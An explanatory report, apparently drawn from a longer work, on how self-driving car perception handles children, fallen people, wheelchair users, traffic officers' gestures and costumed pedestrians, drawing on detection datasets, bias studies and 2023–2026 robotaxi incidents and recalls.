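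His erratic path is harder to handle. If his course swings 30 degrees to one side and the software extends that movement in a straight line, it will predict that he advances only 5 metres in the 2.9 seconds, just to the edge of the car's path, and ends up nearly 3 metres to the side. A longer tracking history would average out the swings, but the software would then take longer to detect a real turn. It is safer to predict a range of positions and slow down if the car's path crosses any likely part of that range.

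More examples of wheelchair users in the training data should reduce missed detections, but they will not correct a prediction module that relies on walking speed or facing direction. A test with someone who moves like Adam should therefore record both how far away the system first detected the person and how far its predicted positions were from the person's actual path. The nuScenes benchmark measures neither for wheelchair users, because its developers excluded the class from detection and tracking evaluation.

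## Children, and people sitting or lying on the road

A toddler in a crosswalk and a man lying in the road are obviously people, but they are borderline cases because definitions and training data mostly describe upright adults. Salay and Czarnecki's anatomical rule requires a standing body, and American codes require a person "afoot", so a man lying in the road meets neither definition. A standing child meets both, but if a developer added a minimum height, for example to stop the system reporting bollards as people, it would exclude the smallest children.

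### Four postures in CityPersons

CityPersons, a dataset of European street scenes, sorts people by posture. Zhang and colleagues report that pedestrians make up 83% of its roughly 35,000 people, riders 10% and sitting people 5%. The remaining 2% or so are classed as "other". The numbers of people below are estimates from these shares.

| Category | Posture | People | Scored as pedestrians? |
|---|---|---|---|
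| Pedestrian | Walking, running or standing | 29,000 | Yes |
| Rider | On a bicycle or motorbike | 3,500 | No |
| Sitting person | Sitting | 1,750 | No |
| Other person | Unusual postures, such as stretching | 700 | No |

The benchmark ignores the last three categories when it scores pedestrian detection. A detector gets no penalty for finding a sitting person, and its score is the same whether it finds all of the roughly 2,450 sitting and "other" people or none of them.

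Zhang and colleagues made the division for a practical reason. Their fixed box is tall and narrow, but a person lying across the road is several times wider than tall. They found no uniform way to align boxes for such postures, so they boxed only the visible part of the body. When they trained their own detectors, they also avoided using these people as examples of background. That is better than how wheelchair users are probably treated in nuScenes, but the detectors still had no examples of a sitting or lying person to learn from.

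A toddler who trips and falls on a crossing is no longer in the scored category, even though she is then least able to get out of the way.

### How far away a small person is visible

A person's height in the image also affects testing and detection. The usual "reasonable" test on CityPersons counts only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. Zhang and colleagues found that an unmodified Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, did badly on an older benchmark because it failed on people between 50 and 70 pixels tall.

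Suppose that a detector needs 50 pixels of height, and that its camera shows an adult at that size from 70 metres. The table gives the distance at which other people reach it and the time that a car at 50 km/h then has left. (The heights and the camera are invented for illustration.)

| Person | Height above the road | Distance | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, standing | 1.75 m | 70 m | 5.0 s |
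| Nine-year-old, standing | 1.35 m | 54 m | 3.9 s |
| Two-year-old, standing | 0.85 m | 34 m | 2.4 s |
| Adult, lying down | 0.30 m | 12 m | 0.9 s |

Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so it would hit the person lying down. The last row somewhat understates what cameras can do. Someone lying across the lane is nearly 300 pixels wide at 12 metres, and a detector trained to find low, wide shapes could detect them from much further away. But training a detector only on upright people doesn't teach it to find those shapes. Lidar might also detect an obstacle there without recognising it as a person.

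### Children and adults compared

The 2019 audit *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* concluded that detectors did clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, by Li and colleagues, later measured the gap with newer detectors and more data. It tested four general detectors that also find cars and traffic lights (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) and four built for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). The images came from CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, an American driving dataset.

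Two annotators independently marked each pedestrian as a child or an adult based on physical appearance, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The annotators agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa between 0.83 and 0.93. They labelled 19,524 adults and only 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and barely occluded.

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

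The average hides a large difference between the two kinds of detector:

| Detectors | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four general detectors | 9.3% | 34.9% | 3.7 |
| Four pedestrian detectors | 38.2% | 52.9% | 1.4 |

Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults, the lowest rate of any detector, but 26.6% of children, more than five times the adult rate. CSP had the narrowest gap in percentage points, mainly because it also missed over a third of the adults. A requirement that only limits the gap would favour CSP, although it missed nearly twice as many children as Cascade R-CNN. The study didn't count false detections, so some of the difference between detectors may come from how readily each one reports a person.

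The paper suggests that detectors miss children because their boxes are smaller. It shows that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small boxes, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A better test would compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. If the gap disappeared, a sharper camera might solve the problem; otherwise the detectors probably need more examples of children. The 50-pixel minimum also makes the published gap a poor measure of the gap on the road. At some distances, adults are large enough to be counted but the children next to them are not, so the gap between a child and an adult at the same distance may be larger than the published one.

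At night the detectors missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults, compared with 41.3% and 18.8% by day. The rise for children is large enough to take seriously. The paper also concludes that darkness widens the gap between children and adults, from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The published percentages are consistent with a total of only 71 children at night, which gives the 63% miss rate a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

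Li and colleagues checked whether the imbalance between the groups affected their result by randomly discarding up to 80% of the adults, and the gap stayed about the same. But random removal shouldn't change the adults' miss rate much anyway, and every version of the test used the same 591 children, so the check can't show whether those children are typical.

These results don't show how often a car would fail to notice a child, because the detectors worked on single photographs, whereas a car receives many images a second and may have lidar as well. Misses in successive images are not independent, since a child who is small and badly lit in one image is small and badly lit in the next. If they were independent, a detector that missed a child 44% of the time would miss the child in ten images in a row about once in 3,700 tries.

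### Newer detectors and posture

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested newer software, including versions of the general detector YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. They studied posture rather than age, so their results don't show whether the gap for children is as large in YOLOv12. They cite an earlier estimate that detectors miss children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, which is close to the ratio for the pedestrian detectors above and far below the ratio for the general ones.

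Their program used marked joints to determine how each person was standing. It classed the legs as "aligned" if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were close together, which usually means that the person is standing still. Detectors were biased against people with aligned legs and people seen from the side. People crossing in front of a car are usually seen from the side, and the movement of a person standing at the kerb is the hardest to predict without a label.

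Detectors missed people more often when their legs were hidden than when their face was. At a low confidence threshold, ALFNet's miss rate was nearly 29 points higher when the left ankle was hidden and about 4 points higher when the nose was hidden. People whose ankles are hidden often have other parts hidden too, so not all of the rise is due to ankles. Still, the result suggests that detectors rely heavily on visible legs, so they may be more likely to miss somebody sitting on the kerb with their legs folded. This is a guess, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test sitting or lying people as separate groups.

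Cascade R-CNN again did best overall and showed the smallest bias on every attribute tested. Although this was a different trained version from the one that missed a quarter of the children, the two results suggest that testing a few attributes is not enough to call a detector fair.

### The child outside a Santa Monica school

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video from the school and the robotaxi. The robotaxi had dropped off a passenger at the school and turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles facing the opposite direction were queueing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, went round its front and crossed quickly behind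 a large SUV. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its right front corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. It also says its peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Police told reporters that she had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

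If Waymo's account is right, neither the girl's height nor her classification delayed the braking. How the car was driving before she came into view is still in dispute. NHTSA opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to examine whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians around. The regulator also expects to examine whether the car kept to speed limits.

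College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, by an advocate of self-driving cars who visited the site, says that the car was speeding in a 15-mph zone. The NTSB places the crash in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of the 15-mph zone, so the robotaxi was under the limit where it hit the child. But it had left the 15-mph zone less than two seconds earlier, and the NTSB has not published its speed in that zone. It had just turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating.

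Two miles an hour could have mattered. With steady braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its speeds before and after. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253$$

units of distance, and stopping completely from 15 mph takes $15^2 = 225$. A car doing 15 mph that began to brake at the same point would have stopped before reaching her. This is simple arithmetic, which assumes equally hard braking and takes Waymo's speeds as given, and it appears in none of the official documents.

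By the same arithmetic, a driver who slows only from 17 to 14 mph uses 93 units, enough to stop completely from 9 mph. Waymo's figure for a human in "this same situation" seems to assume that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. Many drivers may well have been, but a careful one, passing a line of stopped cars with children getting out, might have been going more slowly, and then the model's faster reaction would matter less.

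Waymo presents the crash as evidence that its system improves safety, while Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists it among collisions in which driverless cars were at fault. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so neither description has official support. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records show one earlier contact between a Waymo vehicle and a child.

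No camera on the robotaxi could have seen a girl behind a Suburban, so better detection of children could have helped here only indirectly, by picking out the other children in view, who were a good reason to expect more. A school bus is also a sign that children may be nearby. In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether a Waymo software update had stopped its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around buses and has received no citations since March.

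### The toddler in Noe Valley

On 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, relays his account from the San Francisco Chronicle. A Waymo robotaxi that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes she could easily have been killed.

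According to Waymo, the car was already stopped when Fisher put the stroller in its way, and its sensors had detected him and his daughter. Fisher also told the Chronicle that the car appeared to have detected them and displayed a signal that it was yielding, but he did not wait to find out whether it would.

The disagreement is therefore about what happened within a second or two. The car's log should record when it began to brake, when the girl fell and when the stroller entered its path. Maxwell reports no official finding, and without the log there is no good way to choose between the accounts. The distance slightly supports Waymo's account, because even at 10 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about a metre and a half, so a gap of 4 metres left some room. But the distance doesn't prove that the car would have stopped without the stroller.

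Waymo's account, as Maxwell reports it, also does not explain why the car set off while a toddler was still crossing. Perhaps the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Walking at one metre a second, she would have crossed a 2-metre strip in front of the car in about two seconds, but she fell and stayed in it. Toddlers fall often, so predicting that one will keep walking in a straight line is a poor basis for moving off. Waiting until she had left the car's path would have delayed the car only briefly, and her father would not have had to guess what it was about to do.

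### A person under the car

The Cruise crash in San Francisco in October 2023 involved a more extreme change of posture. A human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. It then moved off with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to Streetsblog USA. Maxwell notes that Cruise then lost its driverless permits.

The robotaxi had tracked her while she was on foot, but after the human driver hit her it detected her only intermittently. Her lower legs stayed in view of a camera on the car's left side. The software briefly detected them but did not classify them as a person or track them. It also registered the collision as a side impact. Its programmed response to a side impact was to pull out of traffic, so the car drove on towards the kerb.

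Legs at road level fit almost no definition of a pedestrian, and more training images of people lying down might not have enabled the system to recognise her. But it could have used other evidence. A person had been in front of the car, something had hit the car, and the system had not detected anyone walking away. That is enough reason to stay still, and the same rule would have kept the Zoox robotaxi from moving beside the fallen scooter rider. Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible when everyone involved is inside a vehicle, so the software should have been required to rule out that someone was underneath before moving.

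### Class, attribute or target

Developers could make "child" a separate class, so that a path prediction module could allow for sudden running and stopping. Annotators can mostly tell children from adults, but a tall twelve-year-old and a short adult look much alike from 50 metres, so the label might switch back and forth as the person got closer. A system like Uber's would discard the person's tracking history at each switch. A separate class would also give a detector few examples to learn from. The nuScenes dataset labels children separately but merges them with other pedestrians for scoring.

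Making "child" an attribute avoids most of these problems. The system would keep the person in the class "pedestrian" and attach an estimate, such as a 70% chance of being a child. The tracker could ignore the estimate, while the planner used it to slow down earlier and allow for a wider range of movement. The system could also raise the estimate near a school. Mistaking a short adult for a child wouldn't do much harm, since the adult would just get some extra room.

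Posture could also be recorded as an attribute. If someone fell, the system would keep tracking them as the same person but change their posture from "standing" to "lying", and the planner would no longer predict that they will walk out of the way. The attribute only works for people the system has detected, so it would not reduce the miss rates in *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

A requirement needs a separate target for children, as it does for wheelchair users, because they have little effect on an overall detection rate. In that study, children were 2.9% of the people labelled. If Cascade R-CNN had missed all 591 of them and done no worse on adults, it would still have found 92% of the people labelled. Crash statistics have a similar weakness. Streetsblog USA reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers,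 but this figure does not give a rate for children.

The target should also state its distances in metres. "Detect 99% of pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall" lets a developer leave out a toddler at 40 metres while counting the father who is holding her hand. A limit in metres includes both of them, as well as a person lying in the lane. The car must then detect all three at the same distance, which depends on its speed and brakes.

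## Police officers, flaggers and road workers

A police officer standing in a junction is on foot, upright and easily hurt, so she is a pedestrian under almost any definition. Unlike other pedestrians, she can direct traffic. Her raised hand overrides a green light, and she can wave a car through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road. A system that detects and tracks her perfectly as a pedestrian can still do the wrong thing, because the label "pedestrian" does not indicate that she has this authority.

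### Who may direct traffic

Article 6 of the United Nations' Convention on Road Traffic puts an authorised official's instructions above signs and signals. It also requires these officials to be easy to identify from a distance, by day and at night, and recommends some standard gestures. An arm raised upright means that everyone who can still stop safely must do so. Arms stretched out sideways stop the traffic that would cut across them, and the official may then lower her arms. The order still applies after that, so a driver who arrives a few seconds later may see only someone standing in the road with her arms down.

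American states write their own rules. In Washington State, it is an offence to wilfully disobey a lawful direction from a police officer, a firefighter or an authorised flagger. Flaggers control traffic at roadworks, usually with a sign on a pole. California extends the duty to school crossing guards wearing their official insignia. A bystander who waves a car out of a side road has no such authority. The wave may be useful because it suggests the bystander has seen the car and will wait, but the driver must still follow the usual rules.

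### Five steps from person to command

To obey someone who is directing traffic, a car has to complete five steps, and each can fail:

| Step | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Detect the person | A passing lorry hides the officer |
| Recognise the role | The officer is in plain clothes, or a surveyor in a reflective vest looks like a flagger |
| Read the gesture | The software mistakes a wave to hurry up for a signal to stop |
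| Decide whom it addresses | The officer waves on the cross traffic, and the car responds |
| Act on it | The software reads "stop" correctly but follows the green light |

If a system got each step right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get the whole sequence right only 77% of the time.

Clothing is weak evidence that someone is directing traffic, because most people in reflective vests are not. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car passes 1,000 people in vests, 20 of whom are directing traffic. Software that recognises 95% of the 20 and wrongly picks out 5% of the others will report 19 real traffic controllers and 49 false ones. The software also needs to take account of what each person is doing and where they are standing.

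The decision to act is hardest when an officer contradicts a traffic light. Software usually has good evidence about the light, which has a fixed position and a few possible colours, and weaker evidence about the gesture. If it simply trusted whichever it was surer of, it would nearly always follow the light. The costs of the possible errors have to count too. Let $p$ be the probability that the person is giving this car a valid order, $c$ the cost of waiting needlessly, and $C$ the cost of entering the junction when the car should have stayed out. If someone seems to signal "stop" at a green light, the car should stop when

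$$pC > (1-p)c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{c+C}$$

If someone seems to wave the car through a red light, it should go only when

$$pc > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{C}{c+C}$$

If entering wrongly is 50 times as bad as waiting, the car should stop once $p$ exceeds 2% but go only once $p$ exceeds 98%. A requirement that sets one confidence threshold for all gestures will therefore be wrong for stopping, going or both.

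Digital Trends reported that the traffic lights at the junction were dark in a demonstration Waymo published in 2019, so this conflict did not arise. It said the car obeyed the officer's signals partly because it had already detected that no light was working. The blog post *Waymo shows off how it obeys a cop redirecting traffic* (brad, 2019) relayed an unconfirmed report that the car had also waited for its remote operations centre to confirm the signal.

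### Labels for people with authority

Because the *nuScenes* benchmark merges police officers and construction workers into "pedestrian", a detector can get a perfect score without distinguishing an officer from any other pedestrian. That is reasonable for testing whether a car detects people, but the benchmark doesn't test the second of the five steps.

The original labels would help only partly, because they describe occupations. A flagger holding a stop sign and a bricklayer eating lunch would both be labelled construction workers. Argoverse 2, a driving dataset from the former self-driving company Argo AI, has a class called "official signaler", which is closer to what the driving software has to detect. But a crossing guard may direct traffic for ten seconds, step back onto the pavement for a minute and then start again. If her class changed each time, a tracker like the one in Uber's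 test car would discard her tracking history just as she walked into the road.

The guard's authority would probably work better as an attribute, like the estimate that someone is a child, recorded along with her latest signal. Annotators would need a short video, because a single photograph often doesn't show whether a raised arm is an order, a greeting or a stretch.

Recognising workers who aren't directing anyone is also useful, because cones, machinery and people in vests suggest that a lane is closed. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June after more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona in which they drove past ramp closure signs into work zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the defect to software that failed to recognise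 the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Eleven more robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes in October and November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes a spokesman who called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The published accounts don't describe any of the eleven cars as disobeying a flagger. The cars missed or overrode the physical signs of a closure, so reading gestures better would not have kept them out.

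### Data for reading gestures

Waymo (2022) says its system can detect a traffic controller's hand signals directly in camera or lidar data. The system also uses key points, which are estimated positions of body parts, to determine which way a person is facing and what gesture they are making. Waymo's description covers the third step and part of the fourth, since the direction an officer faces is a clue to whom she is addressing.

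Academic researchers have worked mostly with small or staged datasets. In a survey of driving datasets, Huang and colleagues describe one called Traffic Police Gesticulous Recognition, which has 21 videos of people imitating eight standard gestures of the Chinese traffic police, filmed indoors or on pavements. They warn that a model trained on these videos may not work on the road, because the settings are unlike those where a car would meet an officer.

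Its labels are also delayed until some time after a gesture begins, which gives a model longer to gather evidence. This makes the task easier, but a good score then doesn't show how quickly the model recognises a signal. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres for every half-second the model takes.

There are other public datasets of police gestures, though Huang and colleagues knew of none. *Gesture Matters* (2026), a study of pedestrian gestures, mentions TCG, which records traffic police gestures as three-dimensional body poses. It also mentions GLADAS, which uses simulated pedestrians seen from the front, and WIVW, a recent collection of real pedestrians' gestures. The study proposes sorting gestures into four classes by body pose, and argues that researchers need more real-world data to compare results properly.

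A person's pose alone is not enough to identify their role. A police officer and a bystander can make exactly the same arm movements, and a skeleton of joints does not show whether someone is wearing a uniform. A system that reduces people to key points has to get the role from another source, such as the camera image, and then match it to the right skeleton.

Vision-language models accept images and text and answer in words, so they might be able to interpret a gesture without training for that task. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) tests this on two new datasets. In Acted Traffic Gestures, a single actor signals to a stationary camera. Instructive Traffic Gestures In-the-Wild was recorded from a car driving around a town during a bicycle race, while police controlled the junctions.

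The acted dataset includes gestures that combine two orders, such as "stop" for the approaching car and "go" for other drivers. These are a good test of the fourth step. A model that recognises every "go" can still send the wrong car into the junction if it doesn't identify which driver the signal is for. Overall accuracy on gesture types would not reveal this error.

The bicycle-race recordings are much closer to real traffic. Some show several officers guiding cars at a junction blocked by police vehicles, and others show a lone officer standing idle beside a few cones. Footage of idle officers is useful because a car must also recognize when someone in uniform is not giving an order. But the researchers published these recordings without labels, which are needed to measure a model's accuracy. The acted videos have detailed labels but show only one person, so it is hard to tell whether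 a model has learned the gesture or that actor's habits.

A useful test would report errors separately for "stop" and "go", because the consequences differ so much. It would include people who wave at friends, hail taxis or direct a reversing lorry. It would also need to run long enough to check whether the system retains an order after the officer lowers their arm.

### The stop order that lapsed

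On 8 May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi approached a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It stopped when an officer signalled it to, but vehicles crossing the junction then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the robotaxi set off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from two secondary reports on Waymo's filing with the US regulator NHTSA, Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

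According to Tiền Phong, a Vietnamese newspaper, Waymo found that its software did not fully maintain a traffic controller's order while the controller was temporarily hidden from view. The company linked no other crash to this fault. It recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet.

Some of the coverage obscures what went wrong. Rivers lists stopping for a police officer among the robotaxis' problems, although this one did stop. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* mentions "a collision involving an officer directing traffic", which could suggest that the car hit the officer. The robotaxi completed all five steps correctly but then failed to keep obeying until the order ended, a requirement the steps leave out.

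At a busy junction, an automated car will routinely lose sight of an officer. As an illustration, if the car and the officer are both standing still, a 12-metre bus crossing between them at 5 metres a second hides the officer for about 2.4 seconds. A line of vehicles can hide her for much longer. If the software keeps an order only while it is tracking the person who gave it, it could drop the order when a single bus passes.

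The Zoox robotaxi that set off beside a fallen scooter rider had a similar fault, and in both cases the car should move only when it has positive evidence that it can. After an officer has ordered the car to stop, that evidence could be a signal to go from her or a colleague, or a clear view that she has left and the lights are working again.

Waymo's cars have also left too early when the signal came from a vehicle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described robotaxis that stopped for a school bus and set off again before the bus had turned off its red lights or retracted its stop arm. A bus displays its signal continuously, so a car can check it again at any moment. Once an officer has lowered her arms, the car may have nothing further to check, so its memory of her signal matters more.

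A strict rule can also cause delays. If the officer finishes her shift while a lorry is in the way, a car that waits for her signal could block the lane for a long time. The car needs a way to end the wait, such as having a remote employee look at its camera images, but a fixed time limit would bring back the original fault.

Waymo took six months after the crash to finish updating its fleet, whereas Zoox had updated its much smaller fleet within two weeks. Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report of NHTSA's notice, says that the recall covers cars with software from before an update of 17 September. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November. According to AutoSpies, the recall became public so late partly because NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing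 how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. It does not report what the regulator asked for.

### Other encounters with police

Several encounters in 2025 and 2026 involved orders that were not standard gestures. In December 2025, a robotaxi with passengers on board turned into a Los Angeles junction where police officers were holding a suspect at gunpoint. Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxi Casually Cruises Through Felony Stop In Progress* describes a video in which the car slowed almost to a stop next to the suspect's truck and officers shouted at it to keep moving, which a human driver would have understood. The car eventually drove on, but the video doesn't establish whether it was responding to the shouting.

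On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that officers could clear debris. In such a "traffic break", patrol cars move slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, and drivers are expected to stay behind them. A Waymo robotaxi tried to get past. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers blocked it with their cars, after which it stayed back. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that the Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. No officer stood in the road, so even a perfect detector of people with authority would not have helped the robotaxi.

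Two weeks later in Phoenix, a robotaxi did obey an officer on foot. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* says that the car drove through tape at a crash scene and got stuck in the junction. Waymo says the tape came loose from a patrol car and fell in front of the robotaxi, which then inched forward. An officer stepped in front of it and signalled it to stop, and it did. He had to contact Waymo's support line to get it to leave, and the car then backed up and took another route.

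Remote staff were also involved in Austin, Texas, on 2 March 2026, when a robotaxi blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. An officer spoke to Waymo through the car's speakers and had the company move the car to a parking garage, according to an Axios report cited by Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes machine-written news summaries. Emergency officials said the delay did not affect any patient. The same summary cites a TechCrunch report that a robotaxi became stranded on Interstate 280 in August 2025 while the Highway Patrol was directing drivers to reverse away from a grass fire.

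In these cases, a hand signal to stop worked in Phoenix, but getting a car to go somewhere unusual took a conversation or failed. That pattern is plausible, since "stop" has one meaning while "reverse down the freeway" depends on the situation. But it rests on a few incidents that attracted attention because something went wrong. Nobody has published how often robotaxis meet officers and flaggers, so the failure rate is unknown. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo told CNN incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Most rides involve no one directing traffic, so that fraction doesn't show how often the cars fail when someone is.

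CNN's investigation also found complaints in San Francisco about close calls with crossing guards. A robotaxi that fails to follow a guard's signals but doesn't hit anyone may never appear in crash statistics. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed to advance. California has adopted rules that let police issue citations to the operators of driverless cars, which would at least create a record when an officer sees a violation.

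### Should anyone in a vest be able to command a car?

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if someone who isn't a police officer waves a robotaxi through a red light. Reflective vests are cheap, and the car can't request identification. But if the car required firm proof of authority, it would ignore plain-clothes officers and flaggers whose coats cover their vests.

Whom the car should obey seems to depend on the order. It could obey a signal to stop from almost anyone, because the formula above favours stopping even on weak evidence. This would give an impostor little new power, since anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. The main danger is that, if the order lasted until someone cancelled it, a prankster could wave once, walk away and leave the car stuck. The car should therefore keep to the order while its view is blocked, but treat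 it as ended once it can see that the person has gone and that nobody else is controlling the junction.

A car needs much stronger evidence of a person's authority before it follows their signal to go through a red light. That evidence can include clothing, a marked police car, cones, the person's position in the junction and the behaviour of other drivers. If cars in the next lane are also moving off against the red light, the person probably has authority, since an impostor would find that hard to arrange. The car should keep making its own checks even when a real officer waves it through. Germany's traffic regulations give police directions precedence over all other rules but leave drivers with their duty of care. A car's checks can still miss a hazard, as in the May crash, when an obstruction hid the other vehicle and the junction looked clear to the robotaxi.

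The case for remote confirmation is strongest when an officer orders a car to reverse, cross a closed lane or leave its planned route. An employee can look at the scene, talk to the officer and judge whether the request makes sense, but only if enough employees are free. In a hypothetical power cut that left 1,000 robotaxis at junctions without working traffic lights, each needing 30 seconds of attention, 50 employees would take ten minutes to help them all. During a large San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of junctions, and Maxwell cites an earlier report that they had been seeking confirmation from remote staff. Officers are also most likely to direct traffic by hand during a power cut, so a car that needs confirmation before obeying them will wait longest when they need it to move.

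## People in costumes, and mannequins that look like people

A detector that relies on shape can miss a pedestrian in an inflatable dinosaur costume, because the costume hides the person's outline, and can mistake a mannequin for a pedestrian. Missing the person is the more dangerous error. Making the detector stricter or looser about shape usually reduces one error but increases the other.

Mannequins cause a second difficulty. Regulators and rating organisations use them in place of people to test automatic braking, so a car has to brake for some objects that aren't people.

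### Cues other than shape

| Cue | How it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | A figure that walks is probably a person | People stand still, and test dummies ride on moving platforms |
| Gait | Arms and legs swing in a regular rhythm | A long costume hides the legs, and some test dummies have moving legs |
| Heat | Skin is usually warmer than its surroundings | A thick costume blocks the heat, and a hot street can be as warm as skin |
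| Context | A figure in a shop window is probably a mannequin | Shops put mannequins on the pavement, and people stand in doorways |
| Persistence | A statue stands in the same place every day | A car passing for the first time has only a few seconds |

Stillness is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 upright figures beside the road is a mannequin or statue, and that all of these stay still for three seconds, as do 20% of people. The chance that a still figure is a mannequin or statue is then

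$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.2} \approx 0.005$$

so 99.5% of still figures are people. (The numbers are invented.) Persistence over days is far stronger evidence. A robotaxi company could mark a statue on its map after its cars had passed it many times, although the software would still have to detect a child climbing on it.

These cues are safer for identifying a figure as a person than for ruling one out. A warm, walking figure is probably a person even if its outline is strange, but a still, cold figure may also be a person, such as someone in a thick coat waiting for a bus. Salay and Czarnecki's height limit of 8 feet (2.4 metres) would likewise exclude a person in a tall enough costume.

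### What developers have published about Halloween

At Halloween in 2015, Google, whose self-driving car project later became Waymo, invited children in costume to its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Fortune (2015) reports that the children stood around parked cars to give the sensors and software extra practice. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How kids in Halloween costumes help improve Google's self-driving cars* (2015), Google asked them to walk around the cars. The company said its cars drove more cautiously whenever they detected children nearby, in costume or not.

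This exercise was a way to collect data, and neither account gives a detection rate. Images taken from a parked car show children close up, so they can't establish whether a moving car would detect a child dressed as a ghost 50 metres away in the dark. Halloween combines costumes with darkness and small children, and the detectors tested in *Bias Behind the Wheel* missed 63% of children at night even without costumes.

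Four years later, Waymo (2019) published camera footage from Arizona of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes. The company said it trains its system on pedestrians of many different appearances, drawing on 10 million miles of driving on public roads. It also said that the system recognises when a scene is unusual, such as a group in dinosaur costumes dancing on a corner, and the car then proceeds more cautiously.

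The second defence is useful because nobody can collect examples of every costume. But the system has to detect that something is there and that it is unfamiliar. A network that must choose from a fixed list of classes can give someone in a dinosaur costume one of those labels with high confidence, so the system probably needs a separate measure of how unusual an object is. Waymo's post doesn't explain how its cars do this or how often it works. At the time, Waymo also promised that its trained drivers would be especially vigilant on Halloween night, but its driverless cars don't have that safeguard.

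### Reflective clothing in braking tests

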